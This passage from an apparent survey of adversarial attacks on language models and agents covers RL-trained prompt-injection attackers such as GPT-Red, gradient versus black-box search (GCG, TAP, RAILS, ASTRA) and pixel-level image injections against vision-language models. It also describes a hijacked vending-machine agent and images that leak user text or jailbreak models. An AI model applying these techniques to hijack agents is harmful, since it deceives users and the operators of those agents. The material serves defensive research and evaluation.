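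They therefore trained the attacker first against GPT-5 nano, then Luna and finally Terra, keeping the tasks and training method the same. Before each switch, they checked that the attacker already succeeded at least occasionally against the next model. The tests used 560 cases from AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks involving shopping, daily life and the code-hosting site GitHub. The attacker was trained only on the GitHub cases. The table gives the ASR in per cent for a single attempt and for at least one success in ten attempts.

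| Final target | Training sequence | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Luna | GPT-4o mini, Luna | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Luna | GPT-5 nano, Luna | 66.3 | 87.5 |
| Luna | GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | 69.6 | 93.8 |
| Terra | Terra only | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Terra | GPT-5 nano, Terra | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Terra | GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | 18.3 | 45.0 |

Training first on an easy target, GPT-4o mini, was not enough, because the resulting attacker beat that model but almost never beat Luna. In the second stage, it again had few successes to learn from. A score of 0% from a newly trained attacker is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, because training may never have got started.

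The overall figures include the GitHub cases used in training. Given ten attempts on Terra, the attacker succeeded on 58.3% of these cases, 45.0% of the daily-life cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. On AgentDojo, which it had not seen, the figure was 29.9%. The attacker therefore still works on new tasks, but less often.

The Terra attacker also worked against other companies' models. With ten attempts and no further training, its success rate on the AgentDyn cases ranged from 21.8% against Gemini 3.6 Flash to 95.4% against DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was 35.5%, which rose to 82.3% after more training on that model. The retrained attacker had a 73.9% success rate against the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection.

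### GPT-Red and its effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained its own attacker, GPT-Red, on a much larger scale and trained the defender models at the same time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement, called self-play. In each round, the software picks a defender, a task and a place for the injection, such as one search result or part of a file. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the content originally in that place. It tests drafts on the defender and submits a final attack, which the software inserts into the defender's task.

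GPT-Red earns a reward when its attack succeeds within the rules, and the defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Automatic checks withhold the reward from attacks that change something a real outsider could not control. As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often repeated one kind of attack, so OpenAI used many defenders.

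GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. It trained against defenders that included older, weaker models, which probably helped it avoid the lack of early rewards that Yin and colleagues encountered. GPT-Red has no access to the defender's weights, but it often receives token probabilities and sometimes a full record of the defender's actions, which is more information than many outside attackers would have. It can also generate images that contain injections, although it has had less training on these.

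OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑Red* (15 July 2026) reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scenarios came from a public competition in late 2025, and the target was GPT-5.1, which was several versions old by the time of the announcement. Training explains only part of the gap, because GPT-5.5 without access to the target did about as well as the humans, and it did much better once it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

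GPT-Red also attacked a deployed AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In simulations, GPT-Red has found injections that agents copy into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

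OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. That older model had probably trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, so the comparison is not with an unprotected model. OpenAI also reports that the training did not reduce the model's normal capabilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests.

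The remaining failure rate varies greatly with the test. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. For the competition's scenarios, where the injections are indirect, The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that "stronger" attacks succeed about 3.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate, but a few weak scenarios may account for most successes. On attacks and task types OpenAI had held back from training, including the stronger half of one set of GPT-Red's attacks, GPT-5.6's resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These tests leave out the other safeguards around a finished product, so they overstate the risk to its users.

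The paper describes the training loop and the rewards, but OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent misuse, so other researchers cannot run it on another company's model, examine the attacks that counted as successes, or repeat the comparison with humans. They also cannot tell how much of the sixfold improvement comes from general resistance and how much from familiarity with GPT-Red's style. Five of the six direct-injection benchmarks consist of attacks that GPT-Red generated, and GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the same source. The sixth, Tensor Trust, contains attacks written by human players, and GPT-5.6 improved on it too.

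Yin and colleagues' results come closest to an outside check. Their small attacker, trained with a published method, often succeeded against both Luna and Terra, so not all GPT-5.6 models are strongly resistant. Their main tests did not include Sol, which may be harder to attack. OpenAI tested a later model, GPT-6 Astra, with its newest internal attackers and reports in the system card that it resisted jailbreaks better than Sol. Yin and colleagues tried their Terra attacker on a different GPT-6 model, GPT-6 Luna, and succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases.

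## Experiments that compare gradient search with black-box rewriting

The scores in the two PromptAttack papers do not show whether gradient search or rewriting works better. The gradient attack changes the developer's template, the rewriting attack changes the sentence to be classified, and the two papers test different models. They also measure success differently. On SST-2, Shi and colleagues' best result for the gradient attack, 56.77, is the fall in accuracy from a single template. Xu and colleagues' best result for the rewriting attack, 75.23, is the percentage of originally correct answers that changed, with nine tries at each sentence.

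A direct comparison needs the same model, the same tasks and the same definition of success. Hofer and colleagues came closest to this in June 2026, when they ran GCG and TAP against the same simulated agents.

### The experiment on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, simulates four settings where an agent might work: an office with email, a calendar and files; a bank; a travel booking service; and the messaging program Slack. It combines users' tasks with attackers' tasks in more than 900 pairs. The attacker's text goes into marked places inside realistic material, such as the body of an email, and an attack counts as successful only if the agent changes the simulated environment as the attacker wanted.

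Hofer and colleagues chose five user tasks and four attacker tasks from each setting, for 80 pairs in all. They ran each attack method four times with different random seeds and tested every resulting injection six times, because agents can behave differently from run to run. Each attack success rate (ASR) is therefore an average over 1,920 runs.

GCG placed 15 learned tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. It ran for 800 rounds with 256 candidates each, or 204,800 per search. The target output was a sentence in which the agent agrees to act. In a smaller test, this worked better than targeting the exact tool call (about 13% against 5%), probably because a tool call contains many tokens and one wrong bracket breaks it. Putting tokens on both sides also worked better than putting all 30 on one side.

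TAP used GPT-5 to write the injections and GPT-5-mini to score the agent's responses. The search ran for at most five rounds and kept up to eight injections after each round, so it tested at most about 100 injections.

Both methods also had a universal version, which searched for one piece of text to wrap around any attacker's instruction. The training set had 18 task pairs from the office, bank and Slack settings. Hofer and colleagues held out the travel setting to test whether the text would work in an unfamiliar environment.

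| Measure | GCG, one pair | GCG, universal | TAP, one pair | TAP, universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR on Qwen3-4B | 23.0% | 24.1% | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| The same, with GPT-5-mini as TAP's attacker | – | – | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| ASR on GPT-5 | below 1% | below 1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| The same, with GPT-5-mini as TAP's attacker | – | – | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Hours per search | 1.5 | 21.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded almost twice as often as GCG. The attacker's instruction on its own succeeded about 25% of the time on Slack, 20% in the banking setting and almost never in the other two, an average of roughly 11% across the four settings. TAP succeeded about 67% of the time on Slack, but universal GCG did at least as well in the office setting.

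On Qwen3-4B, the universal TAP text worked nearly as well in the travel setting as on tasks from its training set, while GCG's text lost more of its effect. On GPT-5, TAP's success in the travel setting fell to zero.

### How far the result supports black-box search

In the GPT-5 results, GCG and TAP differed in their access to the model as well as in their method. GCG needs gradients, so Hofer and colleagues built its strings on open models and then tried them on GPT-5. TAP could query GPT-5 throughout the search. TAP's higher score shows that querying the target helps, but it doesn't show that TAP would beat a gradient search run directly on GPT-5.

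They also could not run TAP on Gemma3-4B, because no available serving software supported tool calls for that model. They ran GCG only on models with 4 billion weights. The comparison in which both methods attacked the same model directly therefore uses only Qwen3-4B.

TAP's lead also depends on which model writes the injections. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, universal TAP scored 10.7% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for universal GCG. TAP still scored higher on single pairs, at 36.6% to GCG's 23.0%. Writing one text that works for many tasks seems to require a more capable attacker model than writing for one known task.

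Some of the failures of GPT-5-mini, the weaker attacker, were refusals. The share of its final outputs that were empty or contained a refusal fell from about 47% to about 23% after Hofer and colleagues changed its instructions. In some cases, it wrote injections that included a warning to the agent not to trust them.

In single-pair mode, TAP can write the whole message, up to 1,000 characters, while GCG can only add 30 tokens around a fixed instruction. This difference cannot explain the whole gap, because universal TAP also works around a fixed instruction and did just as well. However, universal TAP could still write hundreds of characters on each side of the instruction, far more than GCG's 30 tokens.

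Hofer and colleagues used two baselines, the bare instruction and the instruction surrounded by random characters. They did not include a good hand-written template, which would have shown how much TAP's search adds. Against Qwen3-4B, the search may add little, because a message that claimed authority over the agent often succeeded on the first attempt. In LongPIBench, a fixed template of this kind matched or nearly matched GCG. The result on Qwen may therefore come more from GPT-5's ability to write a convincing message than from the tree search.

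GPT-5 was harder to attack. It usually ignored claims of authority, and the successful injections looked like ordinary document content or presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. Often GPT-5 responded with a question instead of acting, which stopped the attack.

The judge's errors probably lowered TAP's success rate. TAP stops searching once the judge's score is high enough, but only 29.4% of the attacks on GPT-5 that the judge, GPT-5-mini, scored as successful actually succeeded. A more accurate judge would have let some of those searches continue.

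The running times aren't directly comparable either, because GCG's hours are time on one H200 graphics processor, while TAP's leave out the computation GPT-5 performs on OpenAI's machines. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) instead counts arithmetic operations for attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. One round of GCG takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and one step of PAIR, with a 13-billion-weight attacker, takes 9.7 × 10¹³. PAIR also needs far fewer steps, so rewriting with a small attacker takes much less computation. Nobody outside OpenAI can make the same count for GPT-5, because its size is not public.

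### Transfer between model families

To test transfer, Hofer and colleagues tried GCG injections built on Qwen3-4B, unchanged, on seven other models. They used 20 task pairs and only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, so the first row is higher than the main result.

| Model | Single-pair injections, ASR | Universal injections, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
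| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the injections still worked on Qwen3-32B, which is almost sixty times as large as the original model. Universal injections retained about three quarters of their original success rate there, compared with two fifths for single-pair injections.

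Outside the family, transfer almost disappeared. Hofer and colleagues conclude that differences in architecture and training matter more than size. But their test cannot fully separate the effect of model family from that of safety training, because all four models from other families were closed commercial products. Testing transfer to an open model of similar size, such as Gemma3-4B, would have been more informative. The test also used a single source model, although Zou and colleagues had obtained their best transfer by optimizing on several.

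Gradient methods are awkward to use with several source models when their vocabularies differ. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, avoid this problem with a random search called RAILS. It makes random token swaps, converts each candidate to text, tokenizes that text separately for each source model, and adds up the losses. Because RAILS has no gradients to align, the models don't need to share a vocabulary. The attacker still needs each model's logits, the scores that the model converts into token probabilities.

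RAILS tested jailbreaks, not injections, and the models it targeted are now old. Suffixes built on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together succeeded on 82.9% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 51.2% of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro. Suffixes built on Llama 2 alone succeeded on 68.3% and 31.7%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the three-model suffixes did slightly worse than those built on Llama 2 alone (12.2% against 14.6%).

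The paper's main transfer table gives 22.0% for GPT-4 Turbo, but that figure comes from a combination that uses Llama 3 instead of Llama 2. The percentages match whole numbers out of 41 requests, so 22.0% is nine successes and 12.2% is five. RAILS could try up to 20 suffixes on each request. The results are good evidence that using several sources helps against some targets, but weak evidence about GPT-4 Turbo.

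RAILS suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than longer ones, even though suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the source model. The longer suffixes probably fit details of the source model that other models do not share, as the later rounds of Zou and colleagues' search seemed to do.

### Random proposals in place of gradients

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token swaps, then computes the actual loss for swaps from that list. An experiment can therefore isolate the gradient's contribution by replacing the shortlist with random tokens and changing nothing else.

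Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, ran this test on 50 examples in which an injection told the model to print one word. Both versions used a 20-token suffix, 500 rounds and 512 candidates per round, and started from the same random tokens. The version with the gradient did better about as often as it did worse. The average difference in the best loss was close to zero, and large differences on single examples shrank when the researchers averaged over several starting points.

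Hofer and colleagues repeated the comparison for agents, using Qwen3-4B in the Slack and office settings. Random proposals had an ASR of about 33%, against 25% for gradient-guided ones. At least one of four attempts succeeded on about 67% of task pairs with random proposals and 50% with gradient-guided ones. If the test covered all 40 pairs from these settings, that last difference is seven pairs, which could be chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that the gradient helped, but not enough evidence to conclude that it made the attacks less successful.

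Nurlanov and colleagues found the same for jailbreaks. On Llama 2 7B, with 20-token suffixes and the same number of candidates for each method, the basic form of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points).

If random proposals do as well as gradients on Qwen3-4B in these ablations, then TAP's lead over GCG cannot come mainly from gradients being a poor guide, because GCG without gradients would also have lost to TAP. The lead more likely comes from differences in the text the two methods can produce and the feedback they use.

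### Why the gradient may help so little

One explanation is that the search is too noisy, because a swap between tokens is too large a jump for the gradient to predict well. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies a related flaw in GCG's ranking. The estimated improvement from replacing one token with another is

(e_w − e_old) · g = ‖e_w − e_old‖ × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where g is the gradient of the target's log probability, ‖…‖ is the length of a vector and θ is the angle between the jump and the gradient. Suppose g has length 1. A token at distance 3 with a cosine of 0.2 scores 0.6, and a token at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.5 scores 0.5. GCG prefers the distant token, although it points in a worse direction and the estimate is less reliable over a longer jump. TAO-Attack ranks tokens by direction first.

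But the gradient does help on some problems. *Claudini* (2026) tested 33 search methods, each with the same amount of computation, on forcing open models to output ten random tokens with a 15-token suffix. Over five models, GCG's average loss was 4.43, compared with 13.01 for RAILS and 12.33 for another random search, PRS. A model that gave every token in Llama 2's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 10.4 per token. If the reported losses are averages per token, as their size suggests, the random searches made almost no progress.

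The type of target probably explains why the gradient helped here and not in the injection tests. An injected instruction already specifies the output the attacker wants, so the added tokens only have to make the model somewhat more likely to follow it, and many different strings may do that. When the target is ten random tokens, the model has no such instruction to follow. Useful swaps are then much rarer, and random proposals are likely to miss them.

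The same experiment gives only mixed support to TAO-Attack's correction. With the methods' original settings, TAO's average loss was 3.26 and GCG's was 4.43. After 100 tuning trials for each method, GCG's loss was lower, at 3.26 compared with 3.46 for TAO.

A second explanation is that the loss poorly predicts whether an attack succeeds. The clearest evidence comes from Nurlanov and colleagues. They kept the strings that RAILS had tried and picked 100, half with the lowest losses and half from different points in the search. They then used a classifier to check which ones led the source model to give a harmful answer. Choosing suffixes this way raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 from 42% to 78%, still with only one final suffix per request. The paper also introduced a loss that penalises the first wrong token heavily, which added only about three points.

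The search had evidently found working suffixes and then discarded them because others had a lower loss. Checking replies also takes little computation. Reading 100 prompts and generating an answer to each takes about as much as two rounds of GCG, based on the figures in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. TAP already checks replies, since its judge scores what the agent did.

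Pandya and colleagues improved the loss. When a language model generates a token, its attention heads assign each earlier token a weight that determines how much it affects the result. Their method, ASTRA, first searches for tokens that shift this weight onto the injected instruction, using only the heads whose weights most affect the attacker's target word. After 350 rounds, it switches to the ordinary GCG loss for another 150.

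One experiment compared ASTRA with GCG on 40 examples, against models fine-tuned with SecAlign, an earlier version of the defence in Meta-SecAlign. With 20 tokens, the attack success rate on Mistral-7B was 75% for ASTRA and 32.5% for GCG. On Llama-3-8B it was only 20% for ASTRA and 12.5% for GCG, but with 25 tokens these rates rose to 57.5% and 32.5%. Both methods had the same number of rounds and candidates, but ASTRA took about twice as long.

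This fits the view that the usual loss is the problem, but it does not show that gradients become useful once the loss improves. A better loss also helps the search choose among candidates, whether gradients or random sampling proposed them, and Pandya and colleagues report no test of the attention loss with random proposals.

The third possibility is that GCG's search budget was too small, and Hofer and colleagues attribute its weakness to unstable optimization within a reasonable compute budget. They used 204,800 candidates per search, not far below the 256,000 that Pandya and colleagues used or the roughly 250,000 that Nurlanov and colleagues used. But a search for a whole sentence of agreement, inside an agent's long prompt, may need more candidates than a search for one word.

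GCG's results depend on the number of learned tokens and on its settings. On the defended Llama-3-8B, its success rate rose from 12.5% with 20 tokens to 45% with 35. Part of this increase may be due to position, since the extra tokens went before the instruction and the first 20 came after it. In *Claudini*, tuning GCG's settings cut its average loss by a quarter, without any new technique or extra computation per attack.

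The three explanations can all be true. The evidence is strongest for the explanation based on the loss, because both ways of correcting the loss produced large gains without a longer search. Noise in the gradient seems to depend on the target. A bigger search budget helps, but it does not explain why random proposals do equally well with the same budget.

### Results in which gradients do better

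For jailbreaks, several comparisons reverse the ranking that Hofer and colleagues found. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on ten open models, all with a system prompt instructing them to be safe. GCG had an average ASR of 28%, compared with 13% for PAIR, the rewriting method from which TAP developed. GCG was ahead on nine of the ten models. When the attacks also had to pass a filter against unusual word combinations, GCG still led by 24% to 13%.

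PAIR's attacker in this test was Mixtral 8x7B, a much weaker model than GPT-5. Given how much worse TAP performed when GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5, the attacker model could account for much of the disagreement with Hofer and colleagues. The tasks also differ. A model's safety training covers harmful requests in many wordings, so the model may still refuse a fluent rewrite, while an injected request to send an email looks harmless.

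The best attack overall in Boreiko and colleagues' test was PRS, with an average ASR of 89%. PRS puts the request into a long hand-written template and improves a suffix by random search, without gradients. The same method made almost no progress on random tokens in *Claudini*, where the researchers had removed its template. A good template can evidently contribute more to a jailbreak than the search does, so that even a weak search is enough.

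Nurlanov and colleagues list published results for TAP itself. GCG beat it on all five open models, including by 43.9% to 7.3% on Llama 2 and 90.2% to 65.0% on Vicuna. Some of these figures come from Boreiko and colleagues' paper, so they are not fully independent confirmation.

*Claudini* also provides the strongest recent evidence for gradient search in prompt injection. AI agents, including Claude Code, wrote, tested and improved new search algorithms in a loop. The researchers then used the best ones against the injection-resistant Meta-SecAlign-70B. Each attack used 20 learned tokens to try to make the model print one chosen word instead of answering a harmless request. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best existing method after automated tuning.

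The agents had developed these algorithms on other models and with random target tokens, so the algorithms did not succeed by fitting weaknesses particular to Meta-SecAlign. Claude's most successful algorithm combined two known techniques. The first starts each position in the suffix as a weighted mixture of many tokens, adjusts the mixture in small steps using gradients, and gradually narrows it to a single token. This avoids many of the large jumps that make GCG's estimates unreliable. The second rescales the gradient as it passes through the model's normalisation layers.

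A low success rate for plain GCG is poor evidence that a model resists gradient attacks. *SecPO* (2026) reports that GCG succeeded 8.7% and 5.8% of the time against two versions of Llama-3.1-8B with different adversarial training. These low rates could mean that the models are robust or that the attack was too weak.

Claudini did not test attacks written by a language model, so it does not show that gradient search beats rewriting on Meta-SecAlign. Making a model print one word is also easier than making an agent call a tool with the right arguments. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods the least effective of those they tried on AgentDojo, where the tasks require tool calls.

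Geng and colleagues also report that their black-box attack beat GCG against current defences. In this attack, a model applies a set of rewriting strategies and responds to feedback.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compared five black-box attacks on agent tasks, giving each the same number of runs against the target. Without a defence, its own method succeeded 52.4% of the time and the next best 23.1%, a larger gap than the one between TAP and GCG on Qwen3-4B. A test of one gradient method and one black-box method, such as Hofer and colleagues', can therefore rank those two methods under its own conditions, but other methods could easily give a different order.

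An attacker who has the model's weights can combine both approaches. Wang and colleagues describe a two-phase attack that combines a black-box method with FlashRT, their faster gradient search. A language model can write a persuasive message that token swaps would be unlikely to produce, and the gradient search can adjust the tokens around it.

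## Image attacks that change pixels by gradient search

Gradient searches over text have to replace whole tokens, and gradients often give poor estimates of the effect of such large changes. Pixel values can change in small steps, which suits gradient search much better. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, are therefore vulnerable to methods that researchers had long used against image classifiers.

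### How an image enters a language model

Most open vision-language models share the design that Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, describe. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each. A projection module then converts these vectors to the same length as the language model's token embeddings. In the first version of LLaVA, an open model that many of these studies attack, the projection is a single matrix. The software joins both sets of vectors into one sequence:

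e = [e_v ; e_p]

Here e_v comes from the image and e_p from the text. The language model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Some models place markers around the image's vectors, but they still process those vectors and the user's words with the same calculation.

An encoder with patches of 14 by 14 pixels divides a 336 by 336 image into 24 × 24 = 576 patches. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same number of image vectors for LLaVA-1.5. An image vector can take any value the encoder can produce, while each text token must have one of the fixed embeddings in the vocabulary, so an image can put the language model into states that no text would.

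A 336 by 336 colour image has 338,688 adjustable values, one each for red, green and blue in every pixel, and each value has 256 levels. A five-token template has only five adjustable positions, each filled from about 50,000 tokens. It takes about 78 bits to specify the template and 2.7 million to specify the image. The larger space helps a gradient search, though it would not help a random one, because the gradient is fairly accurate for small changes and the attacker can change all the values at once.

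### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, which Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting CroPA*, write out step by step. Each round computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and updates every value:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

The loss L is again the negative log probability of the output the attacker wants. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The clipping step then returns any value that has moved too far to the edge of the permitted range:

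|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

The perturbation limit ε is the most that any single value may differ from the original. Papers often write it as a fraction such as 8/255, meaning 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If a value starts at 120 with ε = 8 and α = 2, it must stay between 112 and 128 and can reach either end in four rounds. This limit allows small changes everywhere. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) contrasts it with a limit on how many values may change, which allows large changes in a small area. Attacks that use a limit on the number of values usually take the form of a patch.

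Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose that moving each value by one level in the right direction lowers the loss by 0.00001. If these effects added up, moving all 338,688 values by eight levels would lower the loss by about 27. In real models the effects don't add up exactly, so the search recomputes the gradient after every step.

### The first attacks in 2023

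Before GCG existed, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared text and image attacks meant to make chat models produce short toxic phrases. With up to 30 adversarial tokens, the two text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid such output.

That low rate could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases on the older model GPT-2, each with a working input they had already found by brute force. The better text attack solved only 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The attacks were evidently too weak to show whether a model was robust.

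The image attack by Carlini and colleagues started from random noise and ran for up to 500 rounds with no effective perturbation limit. It succeeded every time on LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. The test was easy in one respect, because any output that contained the phrase counted, even if the model went on to apologise. They describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the other models, but the average changes they report, 0.86 for LLaVA and 2.51 to 3.91 for the others, differ by a factor of about three to five. They also conjectured that a better text search would break chat models, and GCG soon did.

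*Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) showed that a single image can jailbreak a model for many harmful requests. Sun and colleagues describe the method as a search for an image that makes a collection of harmful sentences more likely when the model receives no text. The same image then makes the model less likely to refuse when a user adds a harmful request.

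In these jailbreaks the user is the attacker, but in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) the user is the victim. The attacker sends the user an altered picture or recording, and the user asks a chatbot about it. Because the user gives the chatbot the altered file, the attack doesn't require the chatbot to have access to email or the web.

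Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried two simpler approaches, and both failed. LLaVA and PandaGPT, the open models they attacked, did not follow instructions written visibly in a picture. Searching for an image whose vectors matched the embeddings of a written instruction failed because images and text occupy different regions of the embedding space. PandaGPT's encoder also compresses a whole image into one vector the size of a single token's embedding, which leaves little room for a sentence.

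One paper used gradients to find pixels that made the model state the attacker's instruction in its first reply. That reply became part of the conversation history, and the model followed the instruction in later turns. In one example, LLaVA talked like a pirate while still describing the picture correctly. In another, an altered sound recording made PandaGPT keep mentioning Italy. The attack was not hidden, because the user could read the instruction in the first reply. The paper gives examples but no success rates, and it did not limit how much the search could change the input.

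Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, measured success and set limits. They trained each image on many user requests c at once:

minimise over x: Σ −log P(t_c | x, c)

Here t_c is the output the attacker wants for request c. This is the same kind of sum that Liu and colleagues later used for universal text injections. The victim was a LLaVA model built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and the search took up to 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor. Four kinds of attack each succeeded more than 80% of the time:

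- Printing a fixed message. The output had to match exactly, and Bailey and colleagues tested it on 1,000 requests that the search had not used. Success reached 100%, although the search failed under the tightest perturbation limit.
- Leaking the user's text. The model had to write a valid command that would email the text to the attacker.
- Jailbreaking. Bailey and colleagues judged the answers to 100 new harmful requests by hand.
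- Spreading a false belief. The model had to answer as if the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome.

The last attack needed a different target because most questions have nothing to do with the Eiffel Tower, so the model would answer them the same way with or without the false belief. Bailey and colleagues gave the model the false statement as text, recorded the probabilities it assigned to every possible token, and trained the image to make the model reproduce them. Small shifts in these probabilities carry information even when the written answer stays the same.

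GCG did worse than the image attacks on the same model. Bailey and colleagues gave it 32 tokens, which they report is the number of vectors LLaVA makes from an image. The image still had far more adjustable values, and its vectors did not have to match any token in the vocabulary. The result supports the view that images are easier to optimise, but it gives little indication of how GCG would do with a longer string.

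An image for indirect injection has to work whatever the user asks. The Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), which Mittal and colleagues reproduced, looks for the hardest prompts during the search:

min over δ_v, max over δ_t: L(x_v + δ_v, x_t + δ_t)

The image change δ_v makes the target output more likely, while the change δ_t to the prompt's embeddings makes it less likely. The attacker discards δ_t and uses only the image. Mittal and colleagues confirmed that these images worked across more prompts than images trained on ordinary prompts. The search took more than six hours for 50 images on a 48 GB graphics processor, and the images transferred poorly to other models.

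### Changing the question or only the picture

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues introduced CrossMPI, an attack that changes only the image but is meant to alter how the model interprets the user's question. For example, the model might answer as if it had been asked to name the animal in a photograph of a sheep, when the user had asked a different question about a photograph of something else.

CrossMPI works on the hidden states, the vectors that the language model computes in each of its layers. To find the layers where the question and the image combine, Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer to name the animal in a picture. They then changed the question. In layers 13 to 15 of one MiniGPT-4 model, rewording the question barely affected the classifiers, but asking about a plant instead of an animal lowered accuracy by up to about 25%. The attack uses those layers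 in an extra loss:

L_fuse = Σ ‖H(user's question, altered image) − H(attacker's question, attacker's image)‖²

H is the hidden state, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. The full loss also rewards the attacker's answer and penalises fine-grained noise. The perturbation limit averages 16/255 and is higher near the main object.

Success reached 99.24% when the search used the victim model itself. When the images were built on a different model, success averaged 66.36% across six open models, with 21% on Qwen2.5-VL and an average of 75% on the other five. The higher figures are somewhat optimistic because Yang and colleagues report the result from the best source model for each target.

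The evidence that the middle layers matter is weak. On one target, the attack succeeded 90.16% of the time with the middle layers, 89.20% with the first three and 87.25% with the last three. The paper reports a sample of 500 images per dataset, but most of its success rates match whole numbers out of 102 or 103. If that was the real sample size, the results differ by only one to three images.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, published in August, ignored the language model altogether. Their search brings the encoder's vectors for the altered image close to those for a target image:

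L = mean squared difference between v(altered image) and v(target image)

The encoder v contains only 1.6% to 18% of the weights in the four open models tested, so the search needs much less memory. The attacker also does not have to guess the user's question. In one example, an altered picture of a military tank made Granite-Vision describe an ambulance.

Zini and colleagues paired 1,000 images at random with unrelated targets and asked each model for a one-sentence description. When pixel values could change by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 of 255 levels), the description matched the target for 41% of pairs on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the limit to 51 levels raised the rate to 25% on Qwen but did not raise it on Phi. A viewer would also probably notice changes that large.

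When any wrong description counted as a success, the attack's success rate was at least 93% on every model. Making a model misdescribe a picture is therefore much easier than making it give a chosen description. The attack also cannot directly specify an action or a sentence for the model to output, because its target is another picture.

### MIRAGE and the advertisement on a trusted page

Web agents read screenshots of pages that often include product photographs and advertisements supplied by outsiders. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked in *MIRAGE* whether an advertiser could control an agent through such an image. Their attacker can replace the picture in a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, about a tenth of a 1280 by 720 screenshot, but cannot change the page's code, its buttons or the agent's instructions.

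The search uses a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise in steps, to redraw the original advertisement. The gradient steers each step towards an image that triggers the attacker's action. The search also adjusts individual pixels by up to 16/255, but only in the darkest 30% of the region, where people are less likely to notice. Using only the pixel changes reduced the success rate on LLaVA from 95.7% to 73.6%.

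Dai and colleagues use the model's attention weights, which must add up to 1, to explain how a small region can dominate. Suppose a page produces 576 vectors, 58 of them from the advertisement. If all the vectors have the same attention score, the advertisement gets 10% of the weight. If the advertisement's vectors score 5 points higher than the rest, each gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much weight as each of the others, and the advertisement gets 94% of the total.

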